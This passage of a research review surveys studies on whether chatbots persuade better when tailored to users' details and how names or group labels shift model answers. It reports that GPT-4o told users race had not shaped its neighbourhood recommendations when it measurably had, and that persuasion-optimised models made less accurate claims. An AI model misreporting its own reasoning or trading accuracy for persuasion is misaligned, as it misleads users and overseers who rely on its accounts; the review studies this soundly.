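It's also unclear how GPT-4 used participants' details. Its writing style was about the same with and without them. Salvi and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that it raised different issues with different people. For example, it might have argued about the cost of uniforms with one participant and discipline with another.

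The human debaters who saw their opponent's details apparently gained nothing from them, but they had limited time to read the details and work out how to use them, so I wouldn't conclude that people are bad at tailoring.

### Political messages written for one reader

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) ran a much larger experiment in which GPT-4 wrote all the messages being compared. They asked 8,587 people in the United States for their age, ethnicity, gender, education, religion, occupation, location, party, ideology and political engagement. Most participants then read one message of about 200 words that argued for a position on one of four political issues.

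Some participants read a message that GPT-4 wrote without any facts about them. Others read one based on one to nine of their own details, or on incorrect details. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message added to support for the position, compared with the control group.

| Issue | Untailored message | Tailored to the reader | Tailored to wrong details |
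|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

The untailored message did better on three of the four issues, and clearly better on China and NATO. Its average lead of 1.4 points wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.226). The interval for the effect of tailoring, calculated from that p-value, is roughly −3.6 to 0.9 points. So tailoring may have made GPT-4 less persuasive, and if it helped at all, it probably helped by less than a point.

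Giving GPT-4 more details didn't help either. Messages based on nine facts were about as persuasive as messages based on one, and no particular fact worked better than the others. Tailored messages did work better on people aged 46 or over, such as Amina, than on younger people. But age was one of six characteristics that Hackenburg and Margetts checked, so the difference may be due to chance.

A tailored message might persuade someone less than a generic one because, as Hackenburg and Margetts suggest, the best argument may depend more on the issue than on the reader. If the strongest case for NATO is that it deters invasion, a 200-word message about what NATO means to a retired teacher in Ohio has less room to make that case. GPT-4 may also have been wrong about what different groups believe. Or it may have correctly identified the most common view in each group but written as if everyone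 in the group held it, which could put off readers who don't.

Messages tailored to the wrong details were about half as persuasive as untailored ones (p = 0.016). If a chatbot guessed Amina's background from her name and was right 80% of the time, the averages in the table suggest its messages would gain 0.8 × 4.83 + 0.2 × 3.12 ≈ 4.5 points, compared with 6.2 for an untailored message. Even perfect guesses would have gained only 4.83 points in this experiment. These averages are uncertain, however, and a real system would rarely get every detail wrong.

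### Conversations with 77,000 people

Tailoring might help more in a conversation than in a single message, which gives a model only one chance to use information about the person. In a conversation, the model can try an argument and choose the next one based on the person's reply.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested whether personalised messages persuade more in three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, covering 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average. Personalised models moved people 0.43 points further than models that weren't personalised (interval 0.22 to 0.64). No method of personalisation they tried added more than one point.

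There were three methods:

- **Adding facts to the instructions.** The researchers gave the model the participant's opinion on the issue, as a score from 0 to 100, and the participant's own explanation of it. This method used no demographic facts.
- **Training on personalised conversations.** They trained models further on conversations that had persuaded people, about half of which came with information about the participant. This included the opinion and explanation, plus nine other facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in the opinion and how much the issue mattered to them.
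- **Choosing between draft replies.** The chatbot wrote 12 or 20 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. In about half of the conversations, the second model also saw the same personal information when making its choice.

The 0.43 is not an estimate of the effect of demographic tailoring, because the first method is closer to content matching and the other two mix age, gender and education with people's opinions and reasons.

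Still, the result makes a large effect of demographics unlikely, at least for political opinions. Giving a model someone's age, gender and education, as well as their opinion and their reasons for it, increased its persuasive effect by less than a point, so the demographic facts alone probably wouldn't have done much better.

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personalisation increased the effect by about a twentieth. Other changes made a bigger difference. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people 2.29 points further than models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Two versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.50 points because OpenAI had trained them differently. These gains often came with lower accuracy. When the newer version concentrated on facts, only 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions.

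The effect may be small because people tell the chatbot about themselves during the conversation. If a participant writes that they oppose a new railway because it would run past their house, the model can answer that objection even without a profile from the researchers. A profile then adds only information the participant wouldn't have mentioned.

### Trials from 2026

At the end of 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* listed personalisation among the factors researchers still needed to test systematically. Three papers from 2026 add some evidence, but only two compare tailored messages with untailored ones.

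In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) measured donations in two experiments with 658 and 642 participants. Each participant saw six fundraising posts from different charities and could keep a ten-cent bonus or divide it among the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Some posts were generic, some were tailored to the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity, and some were tailored to a very different reader. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post meant for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

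Tailoring was associated with a gain in the second experiment, and false tailoring with a penalty in the first. The penalty fits what Hackenburg and Margetts found with wrong details. The gain is some of the better evidence for demographic tailoring, but it appeared only in the experiment where the human-written messages came from members of the public writing for people of their own age group, gender, politics and religiosity. These writers may have known better what would appeal to their readers than the behavioural scientists who wrote for the first experiment. The sum involved was also only ten cents, and someone who gives that away might respond differently to a request for fifty dollars.

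In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 Americans read texts on ten political questions. Texts that GPT-4 tailored to each reader's profile changed opinions no more than a neutral text did. The difference was −0.01 standard deviations, but with about 167 people in each group, the true difference could be up to about 0.2 in either direction. The study can't show whether tailoring helped or hurt, because nobody read an untailored text by GPT-4.

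The same paper also shows how easily the main result of Salvi and colleagues can mislead. Dalmiere and colleagues took the 81.2% as the effect of personalisation and used it to decide how many people they needed. They converted it to standard deviations with a standard formula:

d = ln(odds ratio) × √3 ÷ π

An odds ratio of 1.812 corresponds to an effect size of 0.33. The comparison between GPT-4 with and without personal details has an odds ratio of 1.487, or an effect size of 0.22. Detecting an effect of 0.22 takes more than twice as many people as detecting one of 0.33.

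### An AI that argues with the experts

The third paper from 2026, *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang), comes closest to Amina's situation, because its participants asked a chatbot about an unfamiliar topic. The researchers told 407 people in the UK about an invented city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts had recommended setting money aside for the project's risks. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then questioned an AI assistant, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks, and made the decision and the rating again.

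The assistant used the same arguments in all four versions, but its explanations were either tailored or untailored, and its tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis. Half of the participants got tailored explanations, which began with a line like "Let me explain it based on your background in [nursing]" and used analogies and terms from that field. The researchers had asked people about their work, studies and hobbies, so the tailoring was to background more than to demographics in the usual sense. It matches what Hawkins and colleagues call contextualisation, because only the setting of the arguments changed.

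| Assistant | Average fall in confidence in the experts | People who first approved the budget and then rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral, untailored | 11.5 points | 60% (41 of 68) |
| Neutral, tailored | 4.4 points | 54% (39 of 72) |
| Warm, untailored | 4.0 points | 58% (42 of 73) |
| Warm, tailored | 8.2 points | 56% (44 of 78) |

The neutral assistant that didn't tailor its messages reduced confidence in the experts the most. Tailoring made the neutral assistant about 7.6 points less persuasive (interval −14.2 to −1.0, after adjusting for differences between participants). It made the warm assistant about 4.1 points more persuasive, but that interval includes zero (−2.5 to 10.7).

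Yazan and colleagues suggest that references to someone's background suit a friendly assistant but seem out of place coming from a neutral one. That's plausible, but each group had about 100 people, so I'd want to see the pattern replicated before designing a chatbot around it. Across both tones, the average effect of tailoring is −1.7 points, with an interval from −6.4 to 2.9, which is better evidence against a large benefit than for any harm.

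The tailored answers were also about 21 words longer, and the extra words weren't about the flood barrier. Yazan and colleagues suggest that the extra text may have diluted the arguments, much as a message about NATO could lose force by discussing the reader instead. When they accounted for answer length, the effect of tailoring on the neutral assistant was no longer statistically significant. But tailoring made the answers longer, so the analysis can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of length.

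Yazan and colleagues measured reliance by whether people changed their decision in the direction the assistant had argued for. Of the 291 people who first approved the budget, 57% rejected it after talking with the assistant, while only 11 of the 116 who first rejected it switched to approving it. Tailoring made no detectable difference to reliance. Across both tones, 55% of the approvers with a tailored assistant switched, compared with 59% of those with an untailored one. The interval around that difference runs from about −15 to 8 points, so tailoring may still have modestly increased switching. Tailoring also didn't detectably change how much people said they trusted the assistant.

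The decision affected no one and had no correct answer. More than half of the approvers may be less willing to side with a chatbot against their own doctor.

### Why the results seem to disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from using different comparison groups. The 81.2% is for tailored GPT-4 compared with humans, while Hackenburg and colleagues' 0.43 points is for personalised models compared with non-personalised ones. The comparable result from the debates is the 48.7%.

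The two results can also be roughly compared in standard deviations. The 48.7% from the debates is about 0.22, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.45. If opinions on Hackenburg and colleagues' scale have a standard deviation of about 25 points, 0.43 points is about 0.02 standard deviations, just inside the interval from the debates. The debates are therefore consistent with both a benefit of almost half a standard deviation and one too small to notice, and the larger study suggests the benefit is near the small end.

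A simple comparison would need about 39,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.02 standard deviations. Hackenburg and colleagues needed fewer because they took people's starting opinions into account, which removes much of the variation between participants.

Another set of experiments shows the same problem with comparison groups. According to Yazan and colleagues, Lin and colleagues ran three experiments in which every chatbot tailored its answers to people's political preferences. Personalisation seemed to be the most effective strategy when they looked back at the results. They then ran a fourth experiment that included a group without personalised answers, and found no significant difference.

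The topic explains less. Salvi and colleagues found that tailored GPT-4's advantage over humans wasn't statistically significant on topics people tend to have strong opinions about. But the estimate for those topics was +64.2%, with an interval from −14.7% to 216.1%, so there's no good evidence that the advantage was smaller than on other topics. Weak opinions also don't seem to be enough for tailoring to work well, since it didn't for the invented flood barrier, which nobody had an opinion about beforehand.

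Researchers disagree about which facts a model should use. After Hackenburg and Margetts published their results, Teeny and Matz objected that richer psychological information, such as personality traits, would work better than simple demographic facts. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts answered that age, race, gender and party play a large part in people's political attitudes, and that these are the facts political campaigns actually have. They agreed that their experiment didn't prove that AI can't personalise persuasively.

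Party membership predicts someone's view of taxes well, but it may not predict which argument would change that view. A chatbot trying to persuade Amina to cut down on sugar would benefit more from knowing that she doubts she can do it than from knowing that she is a 58-year-old woman. However, when Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's own reasons for their opinions, that also added less than a point. Better information may help, but there's no sign yet that it makes the effect large.

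Some of the more positive results may also depend on what the researchers measured. Hackenburg and Margetts point out that their study directly measured changes in attitude, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited. People can rate a message as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and personality changed people's trust and empathy but didn't consistently change how much they gave to charity.

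### Whether people noticed the tailoring

Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 to use people's details without mentioning them or making the tailoring obvious, because earlier studies had found that people think less of a message once they realise that it targets them. The tailoring may have been too subtle. Participants who read a tailored message were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than those who read an untailored one to say that it would persuade someone "somewhat similar" to themselves. Teeny and Matz argued that GPT-4 hadn't personalised the messages enough, and Hackenburg and Margetts accept that as a possible explanation.

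In the flood barrier experiment, the tailored assistant announced that it was using the person's background, and the researchers had told participants in that group to expect it. Participants noticed the tailoring. When asked on a seven-point scale whether the assistant had used their background, those with a tailored assistant gave an average of 5.6, compared with 3.9 for the others. Even so, tailoring did not make the assistant more persuasive on average.

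The two experiments don't fit the explanation that tailoring failed in the political messages only because it was too subtle, since obvious tailoring should then have done better. Nor do they fit the explanation that people simply resent obvious tailoring, since hidden tailoring should then have had an advantage. But the experiments differ in many other ways, including the topic and the model, so a direct comparison of hidden and announced tailoring could still find a difference.

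## How names and group labels change the model's answers

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the model to tailor its messages. But a name or group label in the input can change a model's answers even without that instruction. Amina responds to the whole reply, so different advice could change whether she trusts the chatbot and how well she thinks it understands her.

### Why a name can affect the rest of the reply

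A language model writes a reply one small piece of text at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible next piece is, given everything in its input, including any names, and picks one partly at random. It learned these probabilities from text that people wrote. In that text, a passage about someone called Takashi is more likely than average to mention Japan, and a passage about someone called Melissa is more likely to contain the word "she". Eloundou and colleagues cite research showing that language models associate names with gender, race, religion, nationality and age.

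Group labels change a model's answers in the same way. In an example from Li, Goel and colleagues (2025), a model might finish the sentence "For dinner, my Malaysian neighbor probably likes eating" with nasi lemak. If the neighbour is Indian, biryani or dosa becomes more likely.

A name should affect the reply most when many different replies would be acceptable. Eloundou and colleagues gave the message "44:4" to a version of GPT-4o mini that hadn't been through the last stage of training. The reply was about a ratio of adults to infants when the user was called Melissa, and about chromosomes and genetic algorithms when the user was called Anthony. The finished model's reply to both was that 44 divided by 4 is 11. One pair of replies doesn't prove that the names caused the difference, since the same name can get different replies on different tries, but it shows what an effect of names might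 look like.

### Swapping names in ChatGPT

Eloundou and colleagues studied first-person fairness, their term for fairness towards the person using the chatbot. For example, someone who asks ChatGPT to help with their own CV could get worse or more stereotyped help because of their name. Most research on algorithmic bias is instead about people whom a system judges for someone else, such as job applicants whose CVs a company screens by computer.

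Researchers took 1.1 million messages that people sent to ChatGPT in late 2023 and early January 2024, and generated new replies as if the sender had a different name. They used only the first message of each conversation, because a different first reply might have changed what the person wrote next.

GPT-4o then compared pairs of replies to the same message, one written for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's. It had to classify whether giving the first reply to a woman and the second to a man would represent a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would, or whether neither would. The prompt didn't include which reply had gone to which user. In earlier attempts that included this information, GPT-4o labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, even after the researchers swapped the genders.

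Some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose ChatGPT picks education half the time, whatever the user's name. In a quarter of pairs, the woman will get education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype. In another quarter, the reverse will happen. Eloundou and colleagues therefore subtracted the second rate from the first, which gives zero here.

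Now suppose women get education 60% of the time and men 40% of the time:

stereotyped pairs: 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%

reversed pairs: 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

net rate: 36% − 16% = 20%

In this simple case, the net rate is just the gap between 60% and 40%.

In a random sample of real messages, the net rate for gender was below 0.1% for every model tested. It was higher for open-ended tasks and highest for writing stories, where the oldest model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, exceeded 2%. The other models stayed below 1% on every task.

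The low average includes many messages that leave no room for a gender stereotype, so it can hide a much higher rate on the messages that do. If one message in a hundred leaves room for a stereotype, a rate of 10% on those messages could produce an average of 0.1%. Across tasks, the measured rate was about twice as high when ChatGPT got the name from memory as when it got the name from custom instructions. The names were the same in both cases, so the way a product presents a name to the model seems to matter.

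Eloundou and colleagues found no significant differences by gender or race in the quality of replies, including their accuracy and clarity. They did find some small differences in style. When they asked GPT-4o which of two replies used simpler language, it picked the one for the woman's name 52.1% of the time. But human ratings of simplicity correlated only loosely with GPT-4o's (0.48), so readers might not notice this difference. The correlation was much higher for ratings of harmful gender stereotypes (0.86).

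GPT-4o generally found fewer harmful stereotypes for race than for gender. Restaurant recommendations were an exception, since ChatGPT might suggest an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name. The race results are less certain because GPT-4o's ratings matched people's ratings less closely for race. The correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and 0.34 for Hispanic and White names.

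These figures describe OpenAI's models in 2024, and other researchers can't repeat the study exactly because the messages are private. The study covered only English messages and changed only the name. Real users with different names may also write differently and ask about different things, and ChatGPT could respond to those differences too.

### Food, clothing and traditions

OpenAI looked for harmful stereotypes in everyday requests, but a model's assumptions about where someone comes from can also be harmless or even welcome. In *Presumed Cultural Identity*, Pawar, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested for such assumptions with 900 first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. They gave four models (Llama, Mistral-Nemo, Aya and DeepSeek) the line "My name is [name]. Help me with the following questions", then asked about food and drink, clothing, or traditions and rituals. They also ran a more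 limited test on GPT-4o mini.

Another language model judged whether each reply favoured one country's culture. Replies with suggestions from several cultures didn't count. The judge agreed with human annotators 91% of the time. Models sometimes favour a culture even when they aren't given a name. The US, Türkiye, China and Italy are among the most common. Pawar and colleagues therefore subtracted the rate for replies without a name from the rate for replies with one.

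Names had the biggest effect on answers to questions about clothing. About 5% of these answers favoured the country the name came from, compared with about 0.1% when no name was given. Llama and Mistral-Nemo made especially strong assumptions based on Korean and Japanese names, and Russian and Indian names also had large effects. Canadian, Swiss and Swedish names sometimes made suggestions linked to those countries slightly less common than when no name was given.

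Many names are common in more than one country. The table shows how often the replies to some of these names favoured each country.

| Name | Countries that the replies favoured |
|---|---|
| Mark | US 10.1%, UK 5.6%, Ireland 3.0%, Canada 1.0% |
| Juan | Mexico 13.9%, US 11.3%, Spain 6.2%, Peru 3.0% |
| Ali | Türkiye 7.3%, Iran 4.7%, Morocco 3.5%, Egypt 2.2% |
| Maryam | Iran 6.6%, Morocco 2.0% |
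| Jun | Japan 19.5%, China 10.1%, Philippines 2.8% |

A Moroccan woman called Maryam would be about three times as likely to get Iranian suggestions as Moroccan ones. Pawar and colleagues call this flattening. They also asked models to list the countries a name might come from and then to choose one. For 92.5% of the Canadian names, the models listed Canada but then chose another country, often the US.

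The US is a reasonable guess because far more Americans than Canadians are called Mark. A model that always picks the most likely country will be right as often as possible, but it will be wrong about nearly every Canadian, and better guessing can't fix this if the model has only the name.

Most replies didn't clearly favour any one culture. About 4% did for names that several countries share, and 7% did for other names. The test also made assumptions more likely than they would be in many real conversations, because questions about clothing and traditions invite cultural answers and the model knew only the user's name. Amina has told her chatbot what she drinks and how her family eats, so her name probably has less influence on its advice.

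### Four ways to signal the same group

Researchers often use names to stand for groups. If a chatbot gives different answers to Tyrone and Greg, researchers may conclude that it treats Black and White users differently. This assumes that the chatbot would respond in much the same way if something other than a name indicated the user's race.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this assumption with 14.8 million prompts. Each asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what starting salary to ask for, or whether an employer or someone else was breaking the law. The researchers chose questions to which the right answer doesn't depend on the user's race or gender. The models had to answer with yes, no or a number. Most of the prompts also contained one of four kinds of demographic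 cue:

| Cue | Example for a Black user |
|---|---|
| Name | A memory note gives the user's name as Tyrone |
| Dialect | The question is in African American Vernacular English: "I done had unexplained weight loss" |
| Earlier conversation | The question follows a chat that a Black man had with a chatbot, about converting a Cadillac Escalade to electric power |
| Stated identity | A memory note describes the user as a Black male |

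The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. For each question, they calculated how far a cue shifted the answer. If a model recommends a salary of $120,000 without a cue and an average of $121,000 with Black-associated names, the shift is $1,000. They then used correlation to check whether two cues produced similar shifts across thousands of questions. A correlation of 1 would mean that the shifts rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

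| Shifts they compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Black-associated names and White-associated names | about 0.99 |
| Black and White users, with the same kind of cue | about 0.98 |
| Black and White users, with stated identities only | about 0.89 |
| Same race, name and stated identity | about 0.84 |
| Same race, earlier conversation and any other cue | about 0.70 |
| Same race, dialect and any other cue | about 0.49 |
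| Same race, any two different kinds of cue | about 0.66 |

Tonneau and colleagues found that the kind of cue a model received about a user's race affected its answers more than the race the cue indicated. A Black-associated name shifted answers in almost the same way as a White-associated name, but quite differently from an earlier conversation with a Black user. This is nearly the opposite of what we would expect if the model adapted to Black users as a group. In that case, any cue that the user was Black should have a similar effect, and that effect should differ from the effect of the matching White cue.

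The 0.99 doesn't show that names had much effect on the answers, however. The researchers measured every shift from the same answers without a cue, and they collected only one to three of those per question from each model. If one of these answers was unusually high by chance, all the shifts for that question would look low. They averaged the answers with a cue over 100 names for each race in each list, which removes most of the chance variation. So even if names had no effect at all, the correlation should be about:

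1 ÷ (1 + 1/100) ≈ 0.99

The result is therefore what we would expect if these models ignored names when answering such questions. It is still evidence against the idea that names make them adapt their answers to race.

Chance can't explain all the lower correlations. The researchers also used about 100 earlier conversations for each race, so if those had no effect either, their correlation with names should also be about 0.99. But their average correlation with the other cues was only 0.70. Dialect is harder to judge because each question had only one dialect version. By the same reasoning, chance alone could lower dialect's correlation with names to about 0.7, which makes the 0.49 less striking.

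The choice of cue also changed which race seemed to get better answers. Tonneau and colleagues tested each of the three models on each of the three topics. In eight of the nine combinations, answers favoured Black users with at least one cue and White users with another, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. On average, results from a single cue differed in direction from the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority isn't necessarily right, but these disagreements show how much a study's conclusion can depend on its method.

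### What the models were responding to

To find out why the cues had such different effects, Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to guess the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users 99.3% of the time when a note stated their race. The rate was 8.6% to 35.6% with names (depending on the list of names), 9.7% with dialect, and less than 2% with earlier conversations. A model's stated guess may not reflect how it processes a question, but many of these cues seem to give a model little information about race.

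A cue can still change the answer in other ways. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from dialect, yet its answers showed the largest differences between dialect and standard English of any model, up to about 8%. Dialect changes the grammar and wording of a question, while an earlier conversation adds a lot of text about another subject. The prompt's reading level predicted the answers for every model and topic. So a model may answer a question in dialect differently because of its wording, without guessing who wrote it.

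This makes it misleading to say that a model "gives Black users different salary advice" when the evidence comes from only one kind of cue. It is more accurate to say that the model gives different advice when the question is in a certain dialect, or when a note states the user's race. The effect on Black users in general would depend on how many of them write in that dialect or have such a note in memory.

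In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues for gender, race and age across seven models, and found that the answers were highly correlated overall. This is compatible with the result from Tonneau and colleagues, who compared shifts in the answers rather than the answers themselves. Almost any model will recommend a higher salary for a surgeon than for a cashier, whatever it knows about the user, so answers can be highly correlated even if the cues have unrelated effects.

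Weeber and colleagues also found that the choice of cue could change a study's conclusions about bias. In one health example, Google's Gemma 3 27B answered yes when given no information about the user. When told "The user is" followed by a gender, it answered yes for a non-binary person but no for a woman or a man. When the user wrote "I am" and then the gender, it answered no to all three. Explicit cues like these produced larger differences between groups than subtler ones, although people rarely state their gender or race when asking a chatbot for advice.

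Names seem to affect answers more in Pawar and colleagues' study than in Tonneau and colleagues', probably because the studies asked different kinds of questions. A model can answer "What should I wear to a wedding?" in hundreds of reasonable ways, and a name can make some of them more likely. There is much less room for a name to change the answer to "Is my employer breaking the law?" when the model has to answer yes or no. The studies also used different names and models, so the result for legal advice doesn't show that a name won't affect a meal plan.

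### Personalisation or stereotyping

Suppose a chatbot suggests historically Black universities to a student. The suggestion is helpful if she said she was Black and wanted that taken into account. But if she only mentioned volunteering for an organisation that serves Black communities, the chatbot has guessed her race and assumed it should affect where she studies.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, used this distinction to test chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They generated about 120,000 requests for recommendations of American universities or of neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some requests stated the user's race, some mentioned things that people associate with a racial group, some used features of a dialect, and some had none of these cues. They then looked up what share of the people in each recommended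 place were of the user's race.

When users stated their race, it had a large effect on the models' recommendations, except for White users. Mentioning things associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect, even though users hadn't asked the models to consider race. Dialect had little effect on which places the models recommended, but it did change the descriptions. The models were more likely to describe neighbourhoods as "chef-friendly" to Hispanic users and "foodie-friendly" to Asian users.

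The researchers also had each user ask whether race had influenced the recommendations. For Black users asking GPT-4o about neighbourhoods, the average share of Black residents was:

| GPT-4o's answer about race | Share of Black residents in the recommended neighbourhoods |
|---|---|
| Race influenced the recommendations | 35.6% |
| Race didn't influence them | 15.9% |
| The request contained no racial cue | 12.5% |

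When GPT-4o told Black users that race had played no part, the neighbourhoods it recommended still had a higher share of Black residents than those it recommended to users who gave no cue about their race. The gap is only 3.4 points, but the other models also showed a gap for users who weren't White. This can happen without deception, because the model writes its explanation from the text of the conversation, which contains no record of what made one neighbourhood more likely than another. Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer is therefore a poor way to check for stereotyping.

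Kantharuban and colleagues tested models but didn't ask users what they thought of the recommendations. They judged the recommendations by whether the user had signalled that race should matter, and real users may judge differently. A user might be pleased with a recommendation that happens to suit them even if they never mentioned their race, or dislike a narrow list of places even if they did.

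Users also find it hard to judge these shifts because they see only their own reply. Amina can tell whether advice about Ramadan applies to her, but she can't see what the chatbot would have told someone called Emily. If her name led to simpler explanations or a less ambitious exercise plan, she would have no reason to suspect it. Still, Eloundou and colleagues cite a survey in which Muslim participants assumed their name was one of the main reasons a language model might assess them unfairly.

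### The case for some inference

When users gave no hint of their race, GPT-4o recommended universities that were, on average, about 78% White. White users got much the same list whether or not they mentioned their race, but other users had to mention theirs to get recommendations with more people like them. Kantharuban and colleagues argue that a chatbot that never considers identity serves people better when they match its default assumptions. They don't think this excuses stereotyping, and they want chatbots to tell users when an inferred identity has affected an answer and let them control this.

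Eloundou and colleagues likewise acknowledge an argument for demographic personalisation in some contexts, which is that it may give users more useful answers on average. Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on how likely it is to be right, how much it helps if it is right, and how much harm it does if it is wrong. If p is the chance that the guess is right, it is worth making when:

p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm

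Suppose there is a 60% chance that someone called Amina fasts during Ramadan. (All numbers here are invented.) The chatbot could add a sentence telling her to talk to her doctor before fasting with diabetes. If she fasts, this could prevent a medical emergency, so call the benefit 10. If she doesn't, it may mildly annoy her, so call the harm 1. The expected benefit is 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the expected harm is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The sentence would be worth adding even if the chance were only 10%.

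The chatbot could instead assume that she fasts and write a Ramadan meal plan with no food during the day. If the guess is right, it saves her some typing, a benefit of, say, 2. If it is wrong, the plan doesn't suit her and may be bad for her blood sugar, a harm of, say, 10. The expected benefit is now 1.2 and the expected harm is 4, so the same guess about the same person isn't good enough to act on.

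The chatbot could give the warning about fasting to everyone with diabetes without guessing, but a reply that covered every religion, diet and family situation would be too long to be useful. A name could help the chatbot decide what to ask about first. Amina can answer "Do you fast at any time of year?" in a few seconds, and the chatbot can then use her answer instead of a guess.

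## Why a name or group label says little about culture

A chatbot that guessed Amina's religion and family background correctly would still have to decide what to change in its advice. It could mention familiar dishes and show a kitchen like hers. Or it could find out how she understands diabetes, who decides what her household eats, and whether refusing a second helping would offend anyone.

*Cultural sensitivity in public health* (Resnicow and colleagues, 1999) distinguishes between surface and deep adaptation for public health researchers. Surface structure is the fit between a programme's materials and a group's visible characteristics, such as its language, food, music, clothing and familiar places. Deep structure covers the cultural, social, historical, environmental and psychological forces that influence the behaviour the programme is meant to change. *Cultural and Contextual Adaptation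 of Digital Health Interventions* (Naderbagi, Loblay and colleagues, 2024) explains that deep adaptation may require knowing how people see the cause, course and treatment of an illness. Researchers often have to interview people to learn this.

Resnicow and colleagues also claimed that surface structure generally makes people more willing to accept a message, while deep structure "conveys salience", meaning that it makes the message matter to them. A picture of lentils might persuade Amina that a leaflet is meant for her, but advice on turning down food politely deals with something that could stop her from following the leaflet. This resembles the claim by Hawkins and colleagues that personalisation mostly affects attention and content matching mostly affects behaviour. Researchers have since tested the idea in trials.

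Surface and deeper features of culture are hard to separate in practice. A picture of food on a leaflet is a surface feature, but sharing a platter affects how much each person eats and whether one of them can eat differently. *Adapting evidence-informed complex population health interventions for new contexts* (Movsisyan, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 35 sources of guidance on adapting health programmes and found gaps in how they turned concepts into practice.

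### Eight elements a designer can adapt

The ecological validity model is a more detailed checklist that therapists and programme designers use. *The cultural adaptation of Western trauma interventions for Indigenous peoples experiencing trauma* (Gran-Ruaz, Rambelo and Williams, 2026) lists its eight elements. This report adds the examples in the table below, which apply the model to Amina, and the last two columns, which estimate how much of each element a chatbot could adapt with only her name or her demographic facts.

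| Element | Example for Amina | Name use | Demographic tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Wording she finds easy and respectful | Only the form of address | Partly, by guessing her language |
| Persons | A chatbot character who seems to share her background | No | Yes |
| Metaphors | A saying she grew up with | No | Partly, from sayings common in the group |
| Content | Advice that takes account of feasts and guests | No | Partly, from typical customs |
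| Concepts | An explanation of diabetes that makes sense to her | No | Only by assuming she thinks like the group |
| Goals | Staying well enough to cook for her grandchildren | No | Only by assuming she wants what the group wants |
| Methods | Changing the family meal instead of cooking separately | No | Only by assuming a typical household |
| Context | What food costs and who does the shopping | No | A little, if her age or job offers a clue |

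Name use barely appears in the table. Demographic tailoring covers more elements, but for the last five it has to assume that what is typical of a group is true of Amina.

Naderbagi and colleagues describe how researchers adapted Step-by-Step, a digital mental health programme, for young adults in mainland China and Macao. In focus groups, experts and members of the public suggested presenting it as a tool for managing stress or improving academic performance, because many people would find it shameful to use a mental health programme. Only translating the text and giving the characters Chinese names would not have addressed that shame.

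### The argument in four steps

The case against relying on names and labels consists of four claims:

1. A name is weak evidence of which group someone belongs to.
2. People within a group differ widely.
3. A group label doesn't reveal what a person believes about the causes of a problem or its remedies.
4. People in different places interpret the same friendly gesture differently.

If all of these claims are true, a chatbot can't reliably infer Amina's beliefs from her name, and she may not take the greeting as intended. But the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

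### From a name to a group

Medical researchers often have records that don't list ethnicity, so they have tested how well names can identify it. In *Surname lists to identify South Asian and Chinese ethnicity from secondary data*, researchers in Ontario compared lists of surnames with how people described themselves in a survey. About 90% of the people flagged by the South Asian list described themselves as South Asian. But the list flagged only 654 of the 1,400 people who did so, because the researchers had removed surnames that are also common in other groups.

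Accuracy also depends on how common the group is. *Outcomes following percutaneous coronary intervention and coronary artery bypass grafting surgery*, a study of heart patients in British Columbia, used the program Nam Pehchan to identify South Asian names. In an earlier test, the program identified 90.5% of South Asians and correctly excluded 99.4% of everyone else, but only 63.2% of the people it flagged were South Asian.

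These figures fit together if South Asians were a small minority of the people tested. Suppose there were 110 of them among 10,000 people:

correctly flagged: 110 × 0.905 ≈ 100

wrongly flagged: 9,890 × 0.006 ≈ 59

share of flagged people who are South Asian: 100 ÷ 159 ≈ 63%

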